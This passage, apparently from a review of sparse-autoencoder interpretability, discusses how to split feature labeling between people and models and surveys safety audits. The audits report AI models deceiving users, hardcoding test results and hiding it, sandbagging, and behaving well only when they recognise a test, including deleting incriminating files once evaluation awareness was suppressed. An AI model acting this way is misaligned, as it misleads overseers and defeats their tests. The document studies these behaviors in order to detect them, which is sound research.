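Labeling errors are unlikely to be independent. If five labels are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 90%, if the errors always occur together. Explainers that use only activating texts tend to fail on output features, which are common in late layers. Many paths end with an output feature, so the last label may be much less reliable than the average.

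Shorter paths need fewer labels. For one analogy about capitals, paths averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Grouping features can also help. If three features in a group each have a 90% chance of a correct label, at least two of the three will be right 97% of the time, again assuming independence. But the labels in a group come from similar texts and often from the same explainer, so they may all be wrong in the same way. The labels may also be too general to tell the features apart, as with the 101 features labeled "plural nouns" that McCann found in Marks and colleagues' annotations.

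The connections can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's predicted influence on another and the actual effect of removing the first feature. A path from input to output through three features has four connections. If each label and each connection has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 48% ($0.9^7$).

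Interventions can reveal a wrong connection but often not a wrong label, because suppressing a feature has the same effect whatever people call it. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a feature that represents any sum ending in 5. On 36 + 59, the effect of suppressing it would be consistent with either label. A problem like 37 + 58 distinguishes the two labels, because the sum also ends in 5 but the last digits are 7 and 8. The researchers could check such labels thoroughly by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They expect labeling to be much harder for subjects such as refusals, where many features differ only by degree and no complete list of inputs exists.

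## Whether the automated part can do without human concepts

When there is no complete list of inputs to check a label against, a person or a model has to recognize the concept in open-ended text. Most automated pipelines use a language model for this. There is an argument for keeping the knowledge needed to recognize such concepts out of AI systems.

In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a risk of human models, by which they mean whatever a system has learned about what people approve of, want or do. In their example, a powerful AI system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the plans. If the system knows about transit but not about people, plans that look good are probably good. If it also knows what people approve of, the plans may look good only because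 they suit the inspectors. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose a share $p$ of a system's labels are right, a right label looks right to a reviewer with probability $a$, and a wrong one does so with probability $b$. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{looks right}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

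Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the system's labels are right ($p = 0.8$) and the reviewer approves 95% of those ($a = 0.95$). If the reviewer also approves 10% of the wrong labels, 97% of approved labels are right. If the system can predict which labels people find convincing, and the reviewer therefore approves 60% of the wrong ones, the figure drops to 86%, even though the system makes no more mistakes than before.

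Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system with a good model of people is close to one that manipulates them, and that bugs could do more harm in such a system. They don't consider their arguments decisive, and they acknowledge that it is hard to find useful work for a system that knows nothing about people. Interpretability could be such work. They don't propose this themselves, but the case for it would need four premises:

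1. Software can extract features and circuits without human concepts.
2. It can rank them without human concepts.
3. People can supply all the names.
4. What people name is enough for safety work.

### Extraction

The SAE's loss supports the first premise, since it contains only reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, describes the penalty as assuming that one sentence or image usually contains few concepts, though a whole dataset may cover many. This assumption doesn't depend on which concepts they are. Early SAEs trained directly on images learned features for edges without any language.

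The objection is that an SAE for a language model learns from activations on human writing, and the choice of writing affects what it finds. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose every sarcastic text in the sample is also hostile, and the model represents sarcasm and hostility as two directions of length 1 at right angles, always active at the same strength $t$. Two separate SAE features would have a sparsity penalty proportional to $2t$. One feature for the sum of the directions gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only

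$$t\,\|d_1 + d_2\| = \sqrt{2}\,t \approx 1.41\,t$$

Training therefore favors the merged feature unless someone adds friendly sarcasm to the sample. Using less text would reduce the human information that goes into the SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs can work with much less data than is common in large-scale training, but recover the same features more reliably with more.

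People also choose the layer and the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* concludes that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. So people must also decide what the decomposition should be useful for.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used human concepts to choose the size of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for image models. They matched features to attributes that people had marked in bird photographs, such as a striped belly. Then they edited one attribute at a time, such as changing a solid breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. For one type of SAE, the matches kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response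 to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The researchers recommend moderate sizes, a conclusion they could not have reached without the annotations.

The method needs no human concepts, but its data and settings bring in a great deal of human knowledge. This is probably harmless with an SAE, which may have directions for flattery and deception but cannot use them against a reviewer because it only multiplies and adds numbers. It is more worrying if the extractor is a capable agent that designs its own experiments, because it could learn about people from the activations it studies. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly note that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them.

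### Ranking

Attribution, ablation and comparisons between two versions of a model rank features by arithmetic alone. But people supply the prompts, the outputs to compare or the collections of text, and these inputs determine which features rank highest.

Even a simple word count can require a person to make a judgment about meaning. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared introspective samples of a model's writing with control samples, looking for nouns that appeared in at least 25% of the introspective samples and at most 0.2% of the controls. Ten nouns qualified for one model, Qwen. The researchers kept the eight that named mental or philosophical categories and dropped "nature" and "universe" as generic vocabulary. With all ten, the share of introspective samples containing at least one of the words would have been 88.8% instead of 81.7%.

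People can make choices like these without defeating the purpose of the split. A person who writes prompts about deception knows what the prompts have in common, while the ranking software receives only activations and gradients. That changes if a language model writes the prompts, as Claude 3 models did for some of the searches in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Features can be ranked without human input, for instance by their average effect on the model's output over random text. Such a ranking would probably favor features for grammar and punctuation, which matter in almost every sentence. The second premise therefore holds for the calculation, but people still have to say what they are looking for to get a useful ranking.

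| Step | Human knowledge that enters | How to avoid a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the SAE | Whatever the writing contains | People or fixed rules select the text |
| Layer and dictionary size | A view of which features are useful | People choose |
| Selection | The concept or behavior of interest | People write the prompts and pick the outputs |
| Explainer | Concepts learned from human writing | People write the labels |
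| Scorer | Concepts learned from human writing | People predict activations, or software measures effects |

Arrangement B, in which a language model names every feature, saves labor but doesn't keep human models out of the automated part. The explainer can write labels because it represents human concepts extensively. Some explainers also learn to write whatever a scorer will accept. Kumar and Garrabrant consider optimization toward human approval most worrying when it happens inside training. Researchers who discard an SAE because its features look meaningless also select for human approval, but more weakly and less often than training does.

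Arrangement C, in which people name only the top-ranked features, might meet the aim, but only if it used a simple extractor and people also wrote the prompts and checked the labels. Marks and colleagues came close to this when they repaired the profession classifier, because people interpreted every feature in the circuit.

### Substitutes for a language-model labeler

Software can still make naming easier for people without writing labels in sentences. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a method that needs no text and no second language model. To find the tokens a feature promotes, they project its decoder direction onto the vocabulary, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. To find the tokens that activate it, they use its encoder weights $e_i$:

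$$\ell_i = W_E\, e_i$$

Each row of $W_E$ is the model's input vector for one token, so a high score in $\ell_i$ means the token tends to activate the feature. Both calculations are useful because they can give different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the input side was informative mainly in early layers and the output side in later ones.

The result is a list of tokens, and a person has to name what they have in common. One feature of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", which a reader can recognize within seconds as words about cold. Another promotes "your" in several languages, including Thai and Lithuanian, so the reader might need a dictionary to see what the tokens share.

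Liu and Deng also automatically flag features whose tokens belong together. To pass, a feature's top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its effect must be concentrated on few tokens. The spelling measure for two tokens $a$ and $b$ is

$$1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-letter changes that turn one into the other and bars denote length. "Cold" and "colder" score 0.67, while "cold" and "ice" score 0. A feature whose tokens are all synonyms with unrelated spellings could therefore fail, even though a person would find it easy to name.

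About a quarter of Gemma 2 features passed, but this share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set after inspecting features by hand. The share was 50% with looser thresholds and 10% with stricter ones. Llama 3 70B's classifications, based on the token lists, matched the software's in 90% to 94% of cases, but the test left out features that met only one or two of the three criteria.

The token lists describe real effects. Removing a flagged feature changed the raw score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with at most about 0.13 for similar unflagged features. But the test measured only one token per feature, on a text that activates the feature strongly, and it doesn't show that the concept a person infers from the list is correct.

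Token lists can also miss what a feature does. Some features influence where the next layer attends, and Liu and Deng could identify these from the weights too. But knowing that a feature attracts attention from later tokens doesn't reveal its subject, so a person would still have to study texts. The method also depends on human knowledge, because the model learned its token vectors from human writing. A method that works from weights can still use a language model, such as the explainer Meng and colleagues trained, which receives only a feature's direction.

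*Annotated datasets* can supply ready-made names. *Steering LLMs?* measures how often a feature is active in each text and predicts a category whenever this frequency passes a threshold. It scores the predictions with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The method has to correct for how common each category is. A feature that is active on every text has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the category's share $s$ of the texts, so its F1 is $2s/(1+s)$. This is 0.67 for a category covering half the texts and 0.02 for one covering 1%, although the feature is useless in both cases. Klotz and colleagues match groups of up to three features to an attribute, since an SAE may split a striped belly into separate features for stripes and belly. Their matches are only as good as the annotations. Neither method can name a concept that nobody has annotated,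 so both are poorly suited to discovering unknown dangers.

Interpretability measures that use no labels can show people which features are likely to be worth examining. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can tell its activating texts from others, even if they can't describe the pattern. The automated versions of this test still use a language model or a small text-embedding model, both of which learn from human writing. Other label-free measures may be unreliable. Klotz and colleagues found that one measure, based on how similar a feature's activating images are, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or random activations. Another measure gave an untrained SAE a higher score than trained ones.

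Clustering lets people name a group of features at once, but it may also use a language model. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), a language model describes each feature in one sentence, then sorts each feature into exactly one of a fixed number of groups. Clustering by direction or by shared activity avoids using a language model, but the groups are less tidy.

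| Substitute | What software provides | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Token lists from weights | Words that activate a feature or that it promotes | Name each list, and study features without a clear one |
| Word statistics | Words typical of one set of texts | Choose the texts and decide which words belong |
| Annotated datasets | The closest existing category | Annotate the data and name everything outside it |
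| Label-free measures | A score for coherence | Write every name |
| Clusters by direction or activity | Groups of similar features | Name each group and check its members |

None of these makes it practical for people to name millions of features, so the third premise does not hold for a complete dictionary. It is reasonable for a short list, since 300 features take about 25 hours to name. Having a second person test each name on 20 texts, at ten seconds per text, adds about 17 hours. People would lose some help with features that depend on context. For instance, Jiang and colleagues tell their explainer to look for patterns that span the marked tokens and the text before them, which a token list cannot show.

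### Whether the named features are enough

The profession classifier supports the fourth premise, because a narrow question and 67 features were enough to repair most of the damage. Comparing models can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for.

Many of the concepts that matter for safety are about people. Deception, for example, means giving someone a false belief. A system without human concepts could detect that a feature has a large effect, but not that it represents deception. People would have to recognize any danger themselves, and they would see only the features the system ranked highly.

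Doing without human concepts is hardest when a dangerous concept, such as a plan to release a pathogen in a subway, is split among features that each look harmless. A list of 300 features contains 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, too many for people to consider. Software can pick out the combinations that are often active together, but most of these will be ordinary, and it takes knowledge of the world to tell which are dangerous.

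A language model could search for such combinations, which gives up the strict aim but may keep part of its benefit. People would then name the selected features without seeing the model's labels. The model's wording could not influence them, although its selection would still determine which features they saw.

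## Safety-relevant findings from divided work

A safety-relevant finding is a claim about what a model does, or would do, that could change a decision, such as whether to release the model or which tests to rely on. A "deception" label on a feature doesn't support such a claim by itself, whoever wrote it, because a model has to represent deception even to summarize a spy novel. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world, and a label is evidence only of the first.

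### Dangerous subjects in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used targeted prompts and automated labels to search their dictionaries for features that might matter for safety. They found features for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, self-improving AI, scam emails and backdoors in code, among others.

The activating texts are often milder than the labels. Those for "treacherous turns" include one about a web platform that brings in advertising once it dominates its market, and another about a prosecutor who is free to break a promise. To see whether the features affected behavior, the researchers held them at several times their highest observed activation:

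| Feature | Strength | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times the maximum | Wrote a C program that reserves one byte too few and never frees the memory |
| Secrecy | 5 times | Planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times | Hailed a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" as a genius |
| Scam emails | 10 times | Wrote an email asking for $1,000,000, after refusing without steering |
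| Hatred and slurs | 20 times | Alternated between racist text and condemning itself for it |

These results show what the features can cause, but not what the model would do without the intervention. The researchers make this point about the hateful features, which forced the model into behavior it was trained to resist.

Two other experiments came closer to explaining ordinary behavior. Both used a prompt in which a user asked the model to forget a word. The model claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a model of this kind. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers held it at twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The researchers say they might not have predicted the conflict feature,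 so the extraction gave them a hypothesis. But they tried only one simple prompt, which can't show how often the conflict feature is also active before honest answers.

The other experiment used attribution to study a refusal. The user asked how to make methamphetamine, and the model's answer began "I cannot". The feature with the largest estimated effect on "cannot" was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The researchers reached this explanation of the refusal without searching for a label.

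In a few cases, the researchers also tried a simpler way to find a direction, without an SAE. They took the positive and negative examples that had led them to a feature and subtracted the activations for one set from those for the other. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected. This result favors features when only a handful of examples are available, but it provides little evidence about classifiers trained on hundreds. The researchers left open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

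They also warned that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. One question they left for later was whether features could reveal that fine-tuning had made bad behavior more likely.

### Ranking before reading: OpenAI's persona features

A year later, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* answered this question for one kind of fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

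The researchers started with an SAE of 2.1 million features and ranked them by how much their activation rose after the bad training. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. They interpreted the features only after this selection, using their own reading, automated labels from OpenAI's o3 model and the tokens that each feature promotes. This is close to arrangement C, except that a language model helped with the naming.

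The strongest of the ten features was active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona to get around its rules. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the models with bad training. The change in its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, but this result is weaker because the researchers had used some of the same misaligned models to rank the features.

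Several of the other nine features have labels that sound harmless, including "misc. fiction/narration" (described as a mixed-genre collection of text), first-person narrative, and understatement. The understatement feature tended to be active in models trained on subtly wrong advice, which gave fewer absurd answers and recommended fewer illegal acts than models trained on obviously wrong advice. Someone searching the labels for danger would have skipped this feature.

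A follow-up study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), used labels earlier in the process. It improved the ranking by canceling out changes that come from training on a particular subject. People then read the explanations of the 200 features with the largest increases in each subject and selected from them, giving priority to jailbreaks, harmful content, deception and sarcasm. If people applied those criteria to OpenAI's ten features, they would probably pass over four: understatement, first-person narrative, and the two about fiction that don't mention sarcasm. Steering 1,000 features takes more computation than reading their labels, but it avoids excluding features whose labels seem unimportant.

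The OpenAI study also found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the ordinary misalignment test. That test detected a problem only when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. A developer who monitored the feature would therefore have a reason to inspect the training data earlier. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the misalignment test, but other tests showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

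Simpler methods also revealed some of these findings. An automated grader had already detected the misalignment from the models' answers, and the researchers needed that grader to choose the ten features. When they gave similar bad training to a reasoning model, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, so a person could have guessed the explanation by reading it. The researchers say they reached the explanation faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. They repaired the model without using features, by training it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%.

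The researchers describe their case as a relatively easy audit. They knew what the bad behavior was, a grader could recognize it, and the training that caused it was short and narrow. Even the ranking based only on the training data put three sarcasm features in its top 100, along with the toxic persona feature. But without a test for the bad behavior, nobody could have used steering to tell which of those 100 mattered, and people would have had to decide from the labels.

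### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness

Anthropic used the same kind of ranking in an audit before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the audit as, to Anthropic's knowledge, the first of its kind on a frontier language model's internals. The audit mainly examined evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, the test results overstate how safe it is.

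The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version from late-stage training with the final one. On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had risen most. The published list has 60 entries, ten for each of six sets of prompts. Most labels come from an automated pipeline, and an asterisk marks those that a person rewrote. Thirteen entries carry an asterisk, but they use only five labels:

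- Fake or suspicious content
- Machine-generated text
- Fictional content and entities
- Rationalism and AI safety
- Sexual roleplay

The researchers singled out the first four features for experiments. This illustrates how people divide labeling effort in practice. They left the software's label "Colons after JSON field names in schemas" unchanged and spent their time on the few features that might support a conclusion.

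The researchers then inhibited these features by steering the model in the opposite direction. They used 100 artificial scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the test in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. The researchers inhibited 14 directions: the four features, six more SAE features, and four directions made without an SAE. Inhibiting any of them made the model mention the test less often. With some directions, it also began to misbehave, in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehavior, so a strong disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

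The smaller effects are less certain. If the true rate of misbehavior were 3%, a run of 100 scenarios would still show none about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). One or two cases with a given direction are therefore weak evidence, while eight or nine are much stronger. The effect also varied by test, with misbehavior rising to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and staying at zero in those about financial crimes. Even with the most effective direction, the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios.

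The four directions made without an SAE are a useful baseline. Each one is the difference between the activations at the end of two short prompts, for example:

$$v = x(\text{“The following is a fictional scenario.”}) - x(\text{“The following is a real scenario.”})$$

Another pair contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation, which gave a direction to inhibit without needing a feature dictionary. In the system card's most detailed example, inhibiting that direction led the model to delete incriminating files that it would otherwise have refused to delete. The model had not mentioned a test in its original answer, so the example suggests that unexpressed awareness of being tested may have influenced its behavior.

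A second method without features compared the outputs of two versions of the model. If $\ell$ stands for a model's raw scores for the next token, the researchers sampled text from

$$\ell_{\mathrm{amplified}} = \ell_{\mathrm{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{new}} - \ell_{\mathrm{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token that scored 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one gets a score of 4, so the amplified model exaggerates whatever has changed. It pointed out tests more often and earlier in its answers, which agrees with the feature ranking.

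The SAE was therefore one of several sources of evidence for the conclusion. The researchers already knew from transcripts that the model mentioned tests more often as training went on. The ranking added evidence that the model's internal representation of fakeness had grown stronger, even when it had only read the prompt. The researchers could then test the idea with contrasting prompts because they knew which sentences to write.

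Anthropic also reports that the ranking found no features for deception or secrecy, but warns that this is far from conclusive. The dictionary or the ranking could have missed such features.

### Less clear results on later models

Anthropic repeated much of this work for Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025. This time, inhibiting evaluation awareness left the results of two misbehavior tests unchanged and slightly increased blackmail in a third. On tests of sycophancy and of resistance to deceiving users, some of the directions used to inhibit it made the model behave worse, but others made it behave better, and random directions sometimes had effects of similar size. Without the random directions for comparison, readers could easily have attributed the worse behavior to reduced evaluation awareness. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on the sycophancy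 and deception tests.

The company had also stopped relying on its blackmail and sabotage scenarios as its main evidence about this kind of risk, because they made the model so aware of being tested. But the model's output in these scenarios often identifies them as tests, so reading the transcripts would have been enough to justify this change.

People inspected the ten features that increased most in Opus 4.5 between several points in training. On the blackmail test, a feature labeled "Narrative storytelling prose" ranked second. This could mean that the model increasingly treated the scenario as a story, but Anthropic says the significance of such trends is unclear. The label and rank were not enough to draw a conclusion without an experiment on that feature.

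Anthropic also monitored a hand-picked set of features during part of the model's reinforcement learning. It saw no substantial rise in those for deception or evaluation awareness. The individual features show how much interpretation such monitoring requires:

| Feature | Where it was active |
|---|---|
| "Fraud/deception" | Roleplay scenarios |
| "Holding back true thoughts" | Cases where the model deceived by omission after a prompt injection, an instruction planted in the text it was reading |
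| "AI goal-directed behavior and instrumental convergence" | A training prompt that told the model to maximize its score |
| One that promotes "loyal" and "faithful" | Tool calls, formatting, seemingly random image tokens and parts of "I'm Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic" |

Only the second row describes behavior that could count against the model, but an alarm based on labels alone would also have gone off for the other three.

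In 2026, Anthropic made stronger claims about Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model to date. According to TechRadar, researcher Jack Lindsey reported internal signals linked to "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" that did not always show up in the model's responses. Feature evidence would be most valuable in such cases because reading the output is not enough, but for the same reason these claims need strong controls. The "fraud/deception" feature in Opus 4.5 could have led to a similar claim if nobody had noticed that the texts were roleplay.

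### Auditing models with hidden behaviors

In all of these cases, the researchers had some idea of what they were looking for. An auditing game removes that advantage by having one group train a model to have a hidden flaw and another group try to discover it. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the flaw was a concealed aim of exploiting errors in how training rewards the model, and three of four human teams found it. The audit also introduced a way to get secrets out of a model without using features, by having it write the user's side of a conversation, so the teams' success rate does not measure what feature labels contributed.

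In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this contribution by giving an automated auditor one extra tool at a time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors such as flattery, a bias toward Russia's geopolitical interests or skepticism about AI regulation. They taught the behaviors through either example conversations or documents describing them, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

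The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs for each model, every tool had 896 chances:

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
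| Writing the user's side, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool provided little benefit on any type of model. It ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the 50 most active features at each token. Another language model filtered out positions where the features had no common theme. The agent then read the labels, so this was a test of arrangement D.

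In the best example for SAEs, the hidden behavior was skepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. Feature labels about AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about specific policies. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that only sample text, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

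Sometimes the agent had the right labels and failed to use them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, and hid that it had done so. The SAE had a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. An experienced programmer who saw that label might have thought of the test cases, so human help is promising at this step, though nobody has yet tested it on these models.

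This problem also occurred with other tools. Petri's summaries directly described a model that became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better with every tool, including the SAE.

The benchmark's models were narrowly fine-tuned, which tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, so they may be easier to audit from the inside than a model whose faults develop gradually. That makes the poor result for SAEs more serious. However, the SAE tool listed only the features most active in the finished model. It did not compare that model with the original, and OpenAI found its persona features through such a comparison. In a separate project that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, an agent compared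 activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training significantly better than agents that used prompts alone.

Text-based tools don't always perform best, either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which access to models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Their own results also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behavior. For the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

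### Known concepts and unknown ones

The evidence against SAEs is strongest when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared classifiers built on SAE features with simple baselines and found no consistent advantage for the SAE classifiers.

A reason to expect this is that an SAE's reconstruction leaves something out. A simple linear classifier multiplies the activation $x$ by a vector of weights $w$, and the result has two parts:

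$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

Each activation is the sum of the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and a reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries captured at least 65% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. If some evidence of harmful intent is in the error, a classifier built on the features may miss it, while one trained on the raw activations can use it.

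The 2025 paper *Position* gives the usual reply, that SAEs are for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. A classifier needs labeled examples, so someone has to choose the categories in advance, which an SAE doesn't require. Templeton and colleagues give an example of choosing the wrong categories, from a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a representation of whether each square held a black or a white piece, but the model instead represented whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

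The persona features and the internal-conflict feature give the reply some support. But *AuditBench* tested exactly this kind of discovery and found that SAEs helped little. These results are compatible if SAEs help mainly by letting people rank features by how much they change or how large an effect they have, and much less by giving an agent a list of labels. Researchers could test this by giving people and agents the same ranked list from a comparison of two models, with and without labels, and counting how many hidden behaviors each group finds.

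### What each arrangement can find

Some important features have no good label, and the effect of this depends heavily on how the work is divided. Wang and colleagues found a weak overall link between label scores and steering. The link was fairly strong for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active per token (a rank correlation of 0.54), but slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero for those with about 520. Discarding poorly labeled features is therefore especially risky for SAEs that keep many features active.

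Arrangements B and D depend on the honesty of the language model that labels the features as well as its skill, since a dishonest model could mislead reviewers by giving dangerous features harmless names.

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence so far, since no experiment has compared the four arrangements on one model.

| Kind of finding | A: people label everything | B: a model labels, people check samples | C: software ranks, people name the top features | D: automated systems investigate, people review |
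|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known concept is present | Poor: people would have to reach the right feature among millions | Good: a label search finds it, if it has a feature and an accurate label | Good: a few prompts bring it near the top, though a simple classifier may detect it better | Good: agents can find features for a named concept, though they sometimes misread their own tests |
| Something changed in training | Poor: nobody can compare millions of features by reading | Fair: labels speed up reading, but the ranking does the finding | Good: OpenAI went from 2.1 million features to ten before naming any | Fair: an agent identified the subject of the training, which is less than identifying the behavior |
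| An unexpected concept matters | Fair: a person might notice anything, but reads very little | Fair: every feature has a label, but people search for words they already have in mind | Good if it affects a chosen output or changed in training, otherwise poor | Poor so far: the agent saw a relevant label and still missed the cheating |
| An important feature has no clear name | Poor: people would probably set it aside as meaningless | Poor: a vague label hides it from searches, and its low score invites removal | Good: steering or ablation can select it before anyone tries to name it | Fair: an agent could steer with it, but agents rewarded for label scores seldom do |
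| A computation is spread over many features | Poor: each feature looks harmless by itself | Poor: accurate labels do not show how features combine | Fair: a circuit keeps the features together, but someone must first choose the behavior to trace | Fair: software groups features well on simple two-step questions and less well on arithmetic |
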